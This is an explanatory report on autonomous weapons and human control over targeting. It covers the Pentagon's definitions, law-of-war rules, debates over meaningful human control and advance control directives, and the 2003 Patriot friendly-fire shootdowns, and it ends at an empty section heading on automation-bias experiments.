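# Human Control over Targeting and Risk-Tiered Review of Autonomous Weapons

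## What an autonomous weapon is and how a target is chosen

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Simple ones have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles as they close on a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Until now, such weapons have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning make it possible to use them against other targets and in other places, and governments disagree about how much of this to allow.

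The United States became the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The directive binds only the US military, but the Red Cross and the diplomats drafting rules in Geneva use much the same test, which is whether the weapon selects and engages targets without a person stepping in.

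### The Pentagon's definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage ...". The weapon selects a target by comparing what its sensors pick up with a description the operators have loaded, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. Engaging the target means attacking it. The 2012 text said "human operator" instead of "operator", but the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference.

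Under the directive, an operator-supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, though people sometimes take it for a milder alternative to autonomy. A person watches it and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, but it fires if that person does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot, and steer the final approach. A missile that locks on after launch can also qualify if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

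Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but "any tank of this model" does not. An operator who sends a weapon after any tank of that model has thus launched an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the model.

A weapon is defined as autonomous by what it can do, but as semi-autonomous by what its makers and users intend it to do. A drone whose software could find and attack targets on its own, but whose crews always pick the target first, seems to fit both definitions. The Pentagon resolves part of this overlap by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, though this rule also depends on how people intend the weapon to function.

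Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire is a decision-support system. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to this software. The directive also excludes cyber tools and mines, even though a mine clearly attacks without further human action.

Officials and reporters often use a shorthand instead of these terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to weapons that nobody supervises. This shorthand obscures the fact that even a supervised weapon chooses its own targets.

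### One attack, step by step

Suppose a brigade wants to stop enemy armour on a road. A surveillance drone finds something moving. An analyst, or a program, identifies it as an enemy tank and not a tractor or a friendly vehicle. A commander decides whether to attack it, with what, and whether the risk to people living nearby rules the attack out. A crew fires. Afterwards somebody checks what the weapon hit and decides whether to strike again.

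In practice, targeting is less orderly than a five-step sequence. Following NATO doctrine, Sari describes a long process in which staff start with a pool of possible targets and apply successive military and legal tests until commanders approve a few. An autonomous weapon usually comes in late in this process, after people have decided what kind of thing to attack and where. Its remaining task is to match a particular object to that description, with far less computing power and information than a headquarters has.

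A person can control the attack by approving each engagement after a target is identified. Without that approval, the weapon does not fire. This requires a working radio link and enough people. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by a single piloted drone in Ukraine. They add that most uncrewed systems become useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link.

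A person can instead watch the weapon and keep the power to stop it, so the attack goes ahead unless they intervene. The usefulness of this power depends on the time available, because a supervisor with four seconds and forty objects on the screen can do little more than shut everything off.

People can also set limits beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. Under the directive, a weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. These limits still work when the link to the operator is lost, but they depend on what people knew at launch. Refugees may later move onto a road that was empty then.

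Most weapons combine these methods. A ship's crew limits the gun to certain kinds of threat and stays ready to switch it off, but does not approve each shot. Assessment is the step most easily missed when a weapon is autonomous, because a munition that explodes out of radio contact cannot send back a picture of what it hit.

### Three rules of the law of war

Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at enemy fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

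Proportionality forbids an attack if commanders expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. There is no formula for comparing the two, and the same strike on a tank can be lawful on an open road but unlawful beside a full hospital.

Precautions are the steps that planners and commanders must take to keep the other two rules. The most important here is verification, which means doing everything feasible to check that the target is military. This duty appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and also binds states outside the treaty as customary law. Verification can fail even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy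 Is Up For Debate* (2026).

Verification must come before the proportionality judgment, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target without knowing what the target is. A commander who fires a missile at a chosen bridge can do both before launch, but one who sends a weapon to look for any tank in a valley does not yet know which object it will attack. The Red Cross holds that the operator must complete verification before launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty concerns the actual object under attack. On his reading, verification stays open until the weapon has found that object, so the operator cannot finish the proportionality judgment at launch either.

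The disagreement matters little for a gun defending a warship, since almost anything that approaches the ship at missile speed is a missile, but it matters a great deal where the target description could also fit a civilian. If the Red Cross is right, many weapons that search for targets on land will be hard to use lawfully. On Sari's view, part of the checking has to take place after launch, and somebody must show that the machine can do it.

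### Six example weapons

The following weapons differ in what they attack and in what is left for a person to do.

1. A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the Phalanx. Its radar and computer search the sky, judge which objects are threats, track them, fire and check for a kill, all without operator input. The crew turns it on and can stop it, so it is operator-supervised.

2. An anti-radar loitering munition, which is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. Israel's Harpy can circle over an area for up to nine hours until it detects signals that match its library of enemy radars, and then it homes in on the source and attacks, as Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). Its users choose the area and the kinds of radar, but no one picks the individual radar.

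3. A drone that homes by itself on a vehicle the operator chose. The operator marks the vehicle on a video screen, and the software follows it for the last stretch, so jamming the link no longer saves it. This is a semi-autonomous weapon.

4. A drone that searches an area for people. Its users give it a boundary and a description, perhaps "a person carrying a rifle", and it attacks whoever fits. Its camera and software would have to tell a soldier from a farmer with a shotgun, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is giving up.

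5. A group of interceptors that attack incoming drones. They divide the targets among themselves faster than a crew could assign them, while a supervisor can call them off. Bondar and Mande put the number of Shahed-type attack drones in Russia's campaign against Ukrainian cities at about 5,300 in October 2025 alone, which gives an idea of why armies want such a defence.

6. A target-recommendation system. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence into a common picture and supports targeting, is the best-known American example. Software of this type proposes targets, people decide, and other weapons do the firing, so it is a decision-support system.

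### Why the definition is in dispute

In 2026 these distinctions became the subject of a political dispute. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) attributes the dispute to different ideas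 of what "responsible AI" means.

The term "fully autonomous" is no clearer, and the directive has no such category. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that can identify and fire on targets without human input. Taken literally, that definition includes the ship's gun, a kind of weapon that navies have used since 1980, unless a supervisor's power to stop the gun counts as human input.

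Some officials who work under the directive have misread it. In 2021 an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons said publicly that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. Allen replied that the colonel was "simply wrong". The policy contained no such rule, nor the phrase "human in the loop". Five years later a defence official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require that either. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting.

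On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a yearly review. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. The directive covers only weapons, but Gallego also asked about AI targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December, and the 2023 text appears to still be in force.

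Bondar and Mande want the new version to cover much more than the old. In their view, the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that gathers sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, so the definition should cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. That makes sense for software that sends weapons to attack without a person in between. But they also write that the directive would then apply to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader. It would include a system that only recommends targets to a human staff.

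Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would keep the categories but define them more precisely. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones would have to search for them one by one. The directive does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still the "specific target group" that the commander selected. If they are, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no extra approval from senior officials. If they are not, the swarm has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, even though no one has altered it.

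Two legislators could both vote to restrict "autonomous weapons" but mean different weapons, because a rule's coverage depends on how it defines the term. Under the 2023 directive, four of the six example weapons are autonomous: the gun, the anti-radar munition, the drone that searches for people and the interceptors. A rule limited to weapons that nobody supervises would cover only the anti-radar munition and the drone that searches for people. Bondar and Mande's widest definition would cover all six.

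A better definition would not settle who decides on targets and at which step of an attack, which weapons (if any) nobody should build, or how much review each class of weapon needs before soldiers receive it.

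## Which targeting decisions should stay with a commander

Governments at the Geneva talks agreed in 2019 that responsibility for obeying the law of war cannot pass to a machine, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts. They have not agreed on which decisions a person must therefore make. Commanders will presumably keep choosing the purpose of an attack and the weapon for it. The dispute is about whether a commander must also choose the particular vehicle or person to hit, or whether it is enough to settle everything else at launch.

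### Three positions

On the strictest view, a person must approve every attack when it happens. Human Rights Watch (2025) came close to this in consultations with the Geneva experts, arguing that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Whoever uses the weapon has to weigh civilian harm in a changing situation, so limits programmed in advance become less reliable over time. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led Army Rangers in Afghanistan, wants a human decision in close combat on the ground. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little that sensors could mistake for a target.

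The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would let a commander decide beforehand what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and leave the weapon to find a target within those limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases this on the fact that the law places its duties on people. Because no person chooses the targets once the weapon is on, a person must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The limits must be tight enough to make that judgment possible across the whole area and period, allowing for any change the commander could reasonably foresee.

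The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and a weapon built to recognise that kind of truck could just as easily hit a family fleeing in one. The ICRC also wants these weapons kept away from civilians and a person to be able to intervene. Most autonomous weapons in service already work within similar limits, as the ICRC (2016) noted.

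Others accept limits set in advance but ask for less. In *Target profiles* (2020), the British campaign group Article 36 wants users to understand the weapon and to control when, where and for how long it is used. The Washington think tank CNAS (2016) said people need enough information and time to judge that attacks are lawful, and must be able to call a halt, but need not supervise the weapon in real time.

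The United States accepts no fixed minimum of human judgment. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, states that the right amount can differ even between functions of one weapon, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. In practice this can mean no human role between launch and impact. The commander must still make the legal judgments and answer for the attack. On this view, it matters most that the weapon does what its commander intended. The paper adds that using a new technology is probably more ethical than refraining if it protects civilians better.

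The ICRC and the United States disagree less than their language suggests, because both allow the legal judgment to be made when a weapon is launched. But the ICRC would set limits for every army by treaty, while the United States would let each army set its own.

### Arguments for a human decision

**Proportionality decisions require judgment about context.** *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) calls the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular case "prudential judgment". More data on past attacks would not supply this ability, because the judgment involves more than numbers.

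Distinction often needs the same skill. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but the law still protects a thief who only wants personal gain. A camera would record the same thing in both cases. People also sometimes hold back where the law might let them shoot. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan watched a girl herding goats circle their position and report it to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not treat the girl as a target, though an autonomous weapon might have, perhaps lawfully.

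In the US view, the commander makes the legal judgment for a whole class of targets at once, so nobody needs to program the law into the weapon. If the weapon can operate only inside an enemy headquarters compound, the area itself is the military objective, as it would be for artillery. If it reacts only to a radar frequency that civilians do not use, a match with that frequency largely establishes that the target is military. The ICRC accepts part of this view. It agrees that when loitering munitions attack radars as part of a strike on an air-defence system, the commander may weigh each expected hit in light of the advantage from the whole attack.

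This answer works where the relevant facts are unlikely to change between launch and impact. It does not help with the thief, whose status depends on an intention, or with the girl, whom the soldiers spared for reasons that no target description covers.

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests that a machine may eventually judge some of these matters faster and more fully than a person. If a child walks into a targeted building after launch, a shell will still hit the building, but a smarter munition could turn away. This is a good reason to build munitions that can break off an attack, but a much weaker reason to let them choose targets, because a missile aimed by a person could also be able to abort.

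**Someone must be answerable.** Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an accountability gap, in which legal and moral responsibility no longer fall in the same place. It makes no sense to punish a weapon. They also describe a "moral buffer", in which the people around a weapon may feel less responsible for what it does. The problem gets worse when complex software behaves in ways nobody programmed.

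US officials reply that there is no gap. They argue that machines "are not intervening moral agents", so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is as responsible as one who uses a rifle. This is sound as a legal rule, and a military can enforce it by making a named officer answer for each launch, but the rule does not make the blame fair. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists knowing the circumstances, being free to choose and being able to foresee the result among the conditions for moral responsibility. An officer who launches a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict meets few of them. The officer may deserve blame for launching it at all, but only if superiors allowed a real choice. Otherwise the officer becomes what Devitt, borrowing a phrase, calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system they did not really control.

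So the answerability argument requires that commanders understand the weapon well enough to predict its effects and that they be free to refuse to use it, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

**A machine should not decide to kill a person.** The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* holds that human agency in decisions to use force is necessary for moral responsibility and human dignity. Ramos argues that AI computes but does not judge, and that software compares patterns of pixels with patterns from its training rather than seeing a child, a rifle or a broom.

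US officials reply that the machine makes no such decision. When a missile homes in on something that fits its program, they write, people are using it to get a particular result and have not delegated a decision to it. The ICRC itself says that a human always makes the decision to launch. But the person who launches an area-searching drone has decided only that somebody fitting a description should die. The objection is that nobody has decided to kill the particular person the drone strikes.

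A better reply appeals to the victims. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same fight, it would be hard to tell the families of those spared that their relatives should have died for the sake of human agency. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, because a lower death toll will not persuade someone who thinks such killing is wrong in itself. The objection is also narrower than people sometimes assume, since it does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles. An anti-tank weapon is a harder case, because it kills a crew whom nobody picked out individually. The ICRC distinguishes tanks from people mainly on legal grounds. A tank remains a military object, whereas a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. This is one reason the ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

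### Arguments for delegation

**Some attacks come too fast for a person to stop.** The US paper says that defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defence missile can hit incoming projectiles far faster and more accurately than a human gunner. When a missile is seconds from a ship, requiring a person to approve each shot would amount to giving up the defence.

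Critics largely accept this case but dispute extending it to attacks that are not urgent. *Operationalising human control*, a post on the military blog Grounded Curiosity, proposes that armies design and use some autonomous weapons at human speed. The ICRC adds that choosing a weapon too fast to supervise does not legally excuse a commander from precautions that a slower weapon would have allowed, and that the law may require the slower weapon if using it was practical. That seems right. Speed is a good reason to delegate when the enemy sets the pace, as with incoming drones, but a poor one when the attacker could have waited ten minutes.

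Speed carries risks even in defence. Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft. US officials say that studies of such accidents often point to operator error, which better training could reduce. Using a fast system safely still depends on how well its crew understands it.

A drone that needs a person's approval to strike is useless when jamming cuts its link to the operator, which happens often in Ukraine. An army under attack will be tempted to use a weapon that finds its own target if the alternative is no weapon at all.

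But there is often a third option. The homing drone among the six example weapons can get past jamming in the last stretch of its flight, and a person still chooses the target. This does not help if the jamming begins before the operator can see a target. For such cases, Devitt's 2021 chapter describes a drone that normally checks a target in several ways, including asking an operator to confirm it. If the drone loses its links and has only its own camera left, its evidence may be too weak to justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw. The ICRC would require weapons that nobody can supervise to destroy or disable themselves once they have served their purpose. Under these rules an army would miss some targets, and a government that thinks it is losing a war may not accept that.

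Fatigue, fear, anger and overload lead soldiers to make mistakes under fire, and software has none of these weaknesses. Zampaglione and colleagues report that even drone pilots far from the battlefield suffer from fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and lead to errors.

Ramos's own experience illustrates the problem. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost, eastern Afghanistan. The Rangers had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos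 immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

Ramos concludes that a machine should inform the decision and not make it, and writes that software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story supports giving a machine an advisory role better than it supports leaving the decision to a person. All the information the platoon had supported the same conclusion, so a machine relying on the same reports would quite possibly have fired too, and removing the person might not have prevented the mistake. But an experienced leader with air support and good communications still got it wrong, which counts against treating human judgment as a reliable safeguard. Operators' tendency to defer to a machine's advice could make their approval an even weaker safeguard.

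The firefight is an example of answerability in practice, because one person knew what had happened and accepted the blame within moments. A single firefight is not enough to establish whether people or machines make more errors.

### Meaningful human control and appropriate levels of human judgment

Diplomats have turned these arguments into a dispute over wording. In March 2026 more than seventy states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. The US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". No treaty includes either side's wording yet, though bills in Congress would write a human role into US law.

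Most versions of meaningful human control require that the user understand the weapon and where it will operate, have enough information and time to judge whether the attack is lawful, set limits on it, and be able to stop it. They differ on when the user must meet these requirements. Human Rights Watch says the user must do so at the time of the attack. The ICRC, which used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to states, allows the judgment at launch if the limits are tight. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by one of the people who developed the idea, counts as human control all the structures through which people manage a war, beyond any single engagement.

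The American standard mostly covers design and preparation. A weapon must work as expected in realistic tests, keep to the time and area its commander intended, and have controls that a trained operator can read and use. It does not specify how much the operator must know or when the operator must decide.

Requiring human judgment is stricter in one respect than requiring human control. United States officials point out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. A rule that required only a person's approval would allow this.

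For the reverse case, suppose a trained crew launches a munition like the Harpy, which has no link back to them, against enemy air-defence radars in a valley with a few scattered farms. The commander has seen recent intelligence, has judged that the expected harm to the farms is not excessive, and has set the area and the types of radar. The munition has passed its tests and will stop searching after nine hours. This probably satisfies the American standard, and the US paper cites anti-radar weapons as a sensible use of autonomy. It fails meaningful human control as Human Rights Watch understands it, because nobody judges the attack when it happens. It also fails the ICRC's conditions, because there are civilians in the area and nobody can call the weapon off. If the enemy parks a radar beside an occupied farmhouse in the eighth hour, the munition will attack the radar based on a judgment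 the commander made before launch.

The United States defends its flexibility by arguing that one rule cannot suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a city. That is true, but a standard with no minimum requirements is very hard to violate. Writers at the Lieber Institute, who are fairly sympathetic to the American approach, warn that it could become "more formal than substantive" without additions such as minimum review procedures and stricter control requirements for the riskiest functions.

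### Advance control directives

If a commander has to make the important decisions before launch, it would help to record them. Devitt proposed doing this in 2023 with an advance control directive, meant for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or out of contact. Devitt modeled it on the advance care directive, in which a patient says which treatments to give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide.

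A commander would prepare a military directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the weapon through many simulated missions, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each choice. The commander would then sign the directive, which would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would also state the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. In the field, the weapon would compare its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive, act only as the directive allows, and keep a record for later review.

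By signing, the commander accepts responsibility for what the weapon does. Devitt adds a condition, again drawn from medicine, that the commander must be fully informed. A patient's consent means little if the doctor left out half the facts, and a commander who received only partial information has likewise not decided freely and cannot fairly be blamed. Devitt argues that a military that thinks an autonomous weapon is acceptable should have to write down why, but does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

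Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Decades of research have found little link between advance care directives and the outcomes that matter to patients, partly because an illness rarely follows the course anyone imagined beforehand. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that its makers can limit what it does. But this addresses only part of the problem, because circumstances also change, and they change faster in war than in most illnesses.

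US officials give the example of a ceasefire. An attack on an authorised target becomes "unintended" if the two sides agree to stop fighting between the authorisation and the strike. A commander might sign a directive at dawn for a drone to search a stretch of front line until noon. At nine the two sides announce a ceasefire, but jamming prevents the drone from receiving the news. The directive may well contain a clause on ceasefires, since anyone can foresee one, but the clause doesn't help because a soldier standing in a trench looks the same on camera before and after the announcement.

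The drafters could address this by having the drone request fresh approval every twenty minutes and return home if none arrives. It would then attack for at most twenty minutes after the announcement, but steady jamming, which is probably why the commander wanted an autonomous drone, would make it useless. An advance control directive can deal with changes that someone foresaw and that the weapon's sensors can detect. For other changes, it can only shorten the time in which things go wrong. It still has some value because it forces people to plan and makes clear who approved what.

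### Writing limits for a drone that searches for people

The drone that attacks "a person carrying a rifle" is the hardest of the six example weapons, and something like it already exists. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that two years ago a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, who were probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that whoever launches the drones knows "everything will be dead" inside the area they chose. By his description, almost all the human judgment went into choosing the area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

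A more careful commander would set more limits. Suppose an enemy squad is likely to cross a strip of abandoned fields before sunrise, and a reconnaissance flight the evening before found no civilians there. The commander might write the limits below. Someone could learn any of the facts in the last column after launch.

| Limit | What the commander writes | A later fact that makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
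| Target | An adult carrying a rifle | The rifle is a farmer's shotgun, or a soldier is holding it out to surrender |
| Area | The fields between the tree line and the canal, 2 km by 500 m | Families from a shelled village are crossing the fields, or a friendly patrol has lost its way |
| Time | 05:00 to 05:40 | A ceasefire began at 05:20 |
| Number of attacks | Two | The first attack wounded the man whom the drone selects next |
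| People nearby | No attack within 30 m of an unarmed person | A family is sheltering in a shed that the camera cannot see into |
| Loss of contact | Stop searching after 60 seconds without a signal | The squad surrendered during those 60 seconds |

Tighter limits on time and area help with some of these, because fewer things can change during the search. This is the reasoning behind the ICRC's limits. Suppose civilians enter the fields at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters is 1 − e^(−0.067), or about 6 percent, during a forty-minute search, and 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59 percent, during a nine-hour search.

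An attack can itself cause soldiers to surrender or be wounded. This is most likely just after the first explosion, when the drone is looking for its second target, so a shorter search does not remove the risk of attacking them. The commander could allow only one attack per launch and have a person look before the next, which would protect survivors wounded by the first attack. It would not protect a soldier who was already surrendering when the drone arrived. The ICRC notes that to a sensor, a man laying down his weapon to surrender may look much like a man about to raise it and fire. The legal problem is worse with swarms, because swarms that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

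Of these facts, only the ceasefire, the nearby civilians and the friendly patrol would concern a commander who used the drone against a radar in those fields. A radar cannot surrender, and farmers do not carry them. To use the drone against people, the commander would need software that could tell, in the last seconds and without human help, whether a particular person is still fighting. The American position would allow such a drone if tests showed that the software could do this. The ICRC doubts that any general target description could make that distinction.

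If the link works well enough for an operator to look at the fields, the commander can also use the homing drone or another weapon that a person aims. Under the ICRC's reading of the rules on precautions, the commander may then have to use one of those weapons instead.

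## How to tell whether human control is real

Nearly every proposal for controlling autonomous weapons relies on a person to catch mistakes, whether by approving each strike, watching a gun or setting limits before launch. But a person can do any of these and still only confirm what the software has already determined. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine gave no alarm.

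The public evidence is mainly accident inquiries, disputed press reports and survey experiments. These sources are more useful for understanding how human control fails than for estimating how often it fails.

### What a person needs

A person needs enough time to examine the evidence and change the outcome. Without that time, reviewers spend the same few seconds on easy and hard cases and approve targets as fast as the software produces them.

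Extra time to review a recommendation helps little unless operators have information from a source other than the machine. An operator who checks the recommendation against the radar track or database behind it can only confirm that the software read its data correctly. Without an independent source, several people may approve the same wrong target.

Training has to cover the ways the system fails. A crew that has only rehearsed the routine will pass its drills, but it won't know which objects the software confuses and will be slow to doubt the software when something unusual happens.

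Officers are usually allowed to refuse a target, but they may not dare to if a refusal requires a long explanation and an approval requires none, or if headquarters expects a certain number of targets a day. Refusals then become rare, especially when the pace picks up.

The person must also be able to stop the attack. To do so, they must know which mode the weapon is in, the command must reach the weapon, and the weapon must respond before it hits anything. Crews seldom use the stop control, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until someone unexpectedly orders a stop.

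### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Most of these things were missing when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode, it is therefore an operator-supervised weapon.

Early on March 23, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for that class were broad enough to cover many missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent an electronic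 query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the crew did not know about.

The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. They also could not see the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

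The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, to study the shootdowns. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives a different time for the same decision, under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, though neither source explains the difference. A rule requiring a minimum review time would have to specify when timing begins.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the effect of a command to fire. There was no ballistic missile, but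 the interceptor's seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) recounts that the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Involving three groups did not protect the pilot, probably because they all relied on the same false track. The new check also created another way to fire by accident.

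US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which might look excellent in a test report. But there were so few enemy missiles that even this low rate made 18 percent of the engagements mistakes. To judge whether operators can cope, one therefore needs to know how many harmless objects will pass in front of the weapon.

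US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined no one, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order to fire on the F/A-18, reasoning that the evidence available at the time justified aborting the shot after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because both crews had done what the Army taught them.

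Hawley traces the accidents to much earlier decisions. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and its developers assumed that operators would make up for this, but nobody tested whether they could. In 1992, Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut crews' training and experience. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated, and officials treated little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to meet the requirement for human control.

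The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 far too often. Patriot is an old system and its software has changed since, so the test is only weak evidence about a new weapon. But it is still common to assume that operators will catch the software's mistakes, and a review board can ask whether anyone has tested that assumption.

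People can also reject a machine's output when it is correct, a mistake researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

### Experiments on automation bias

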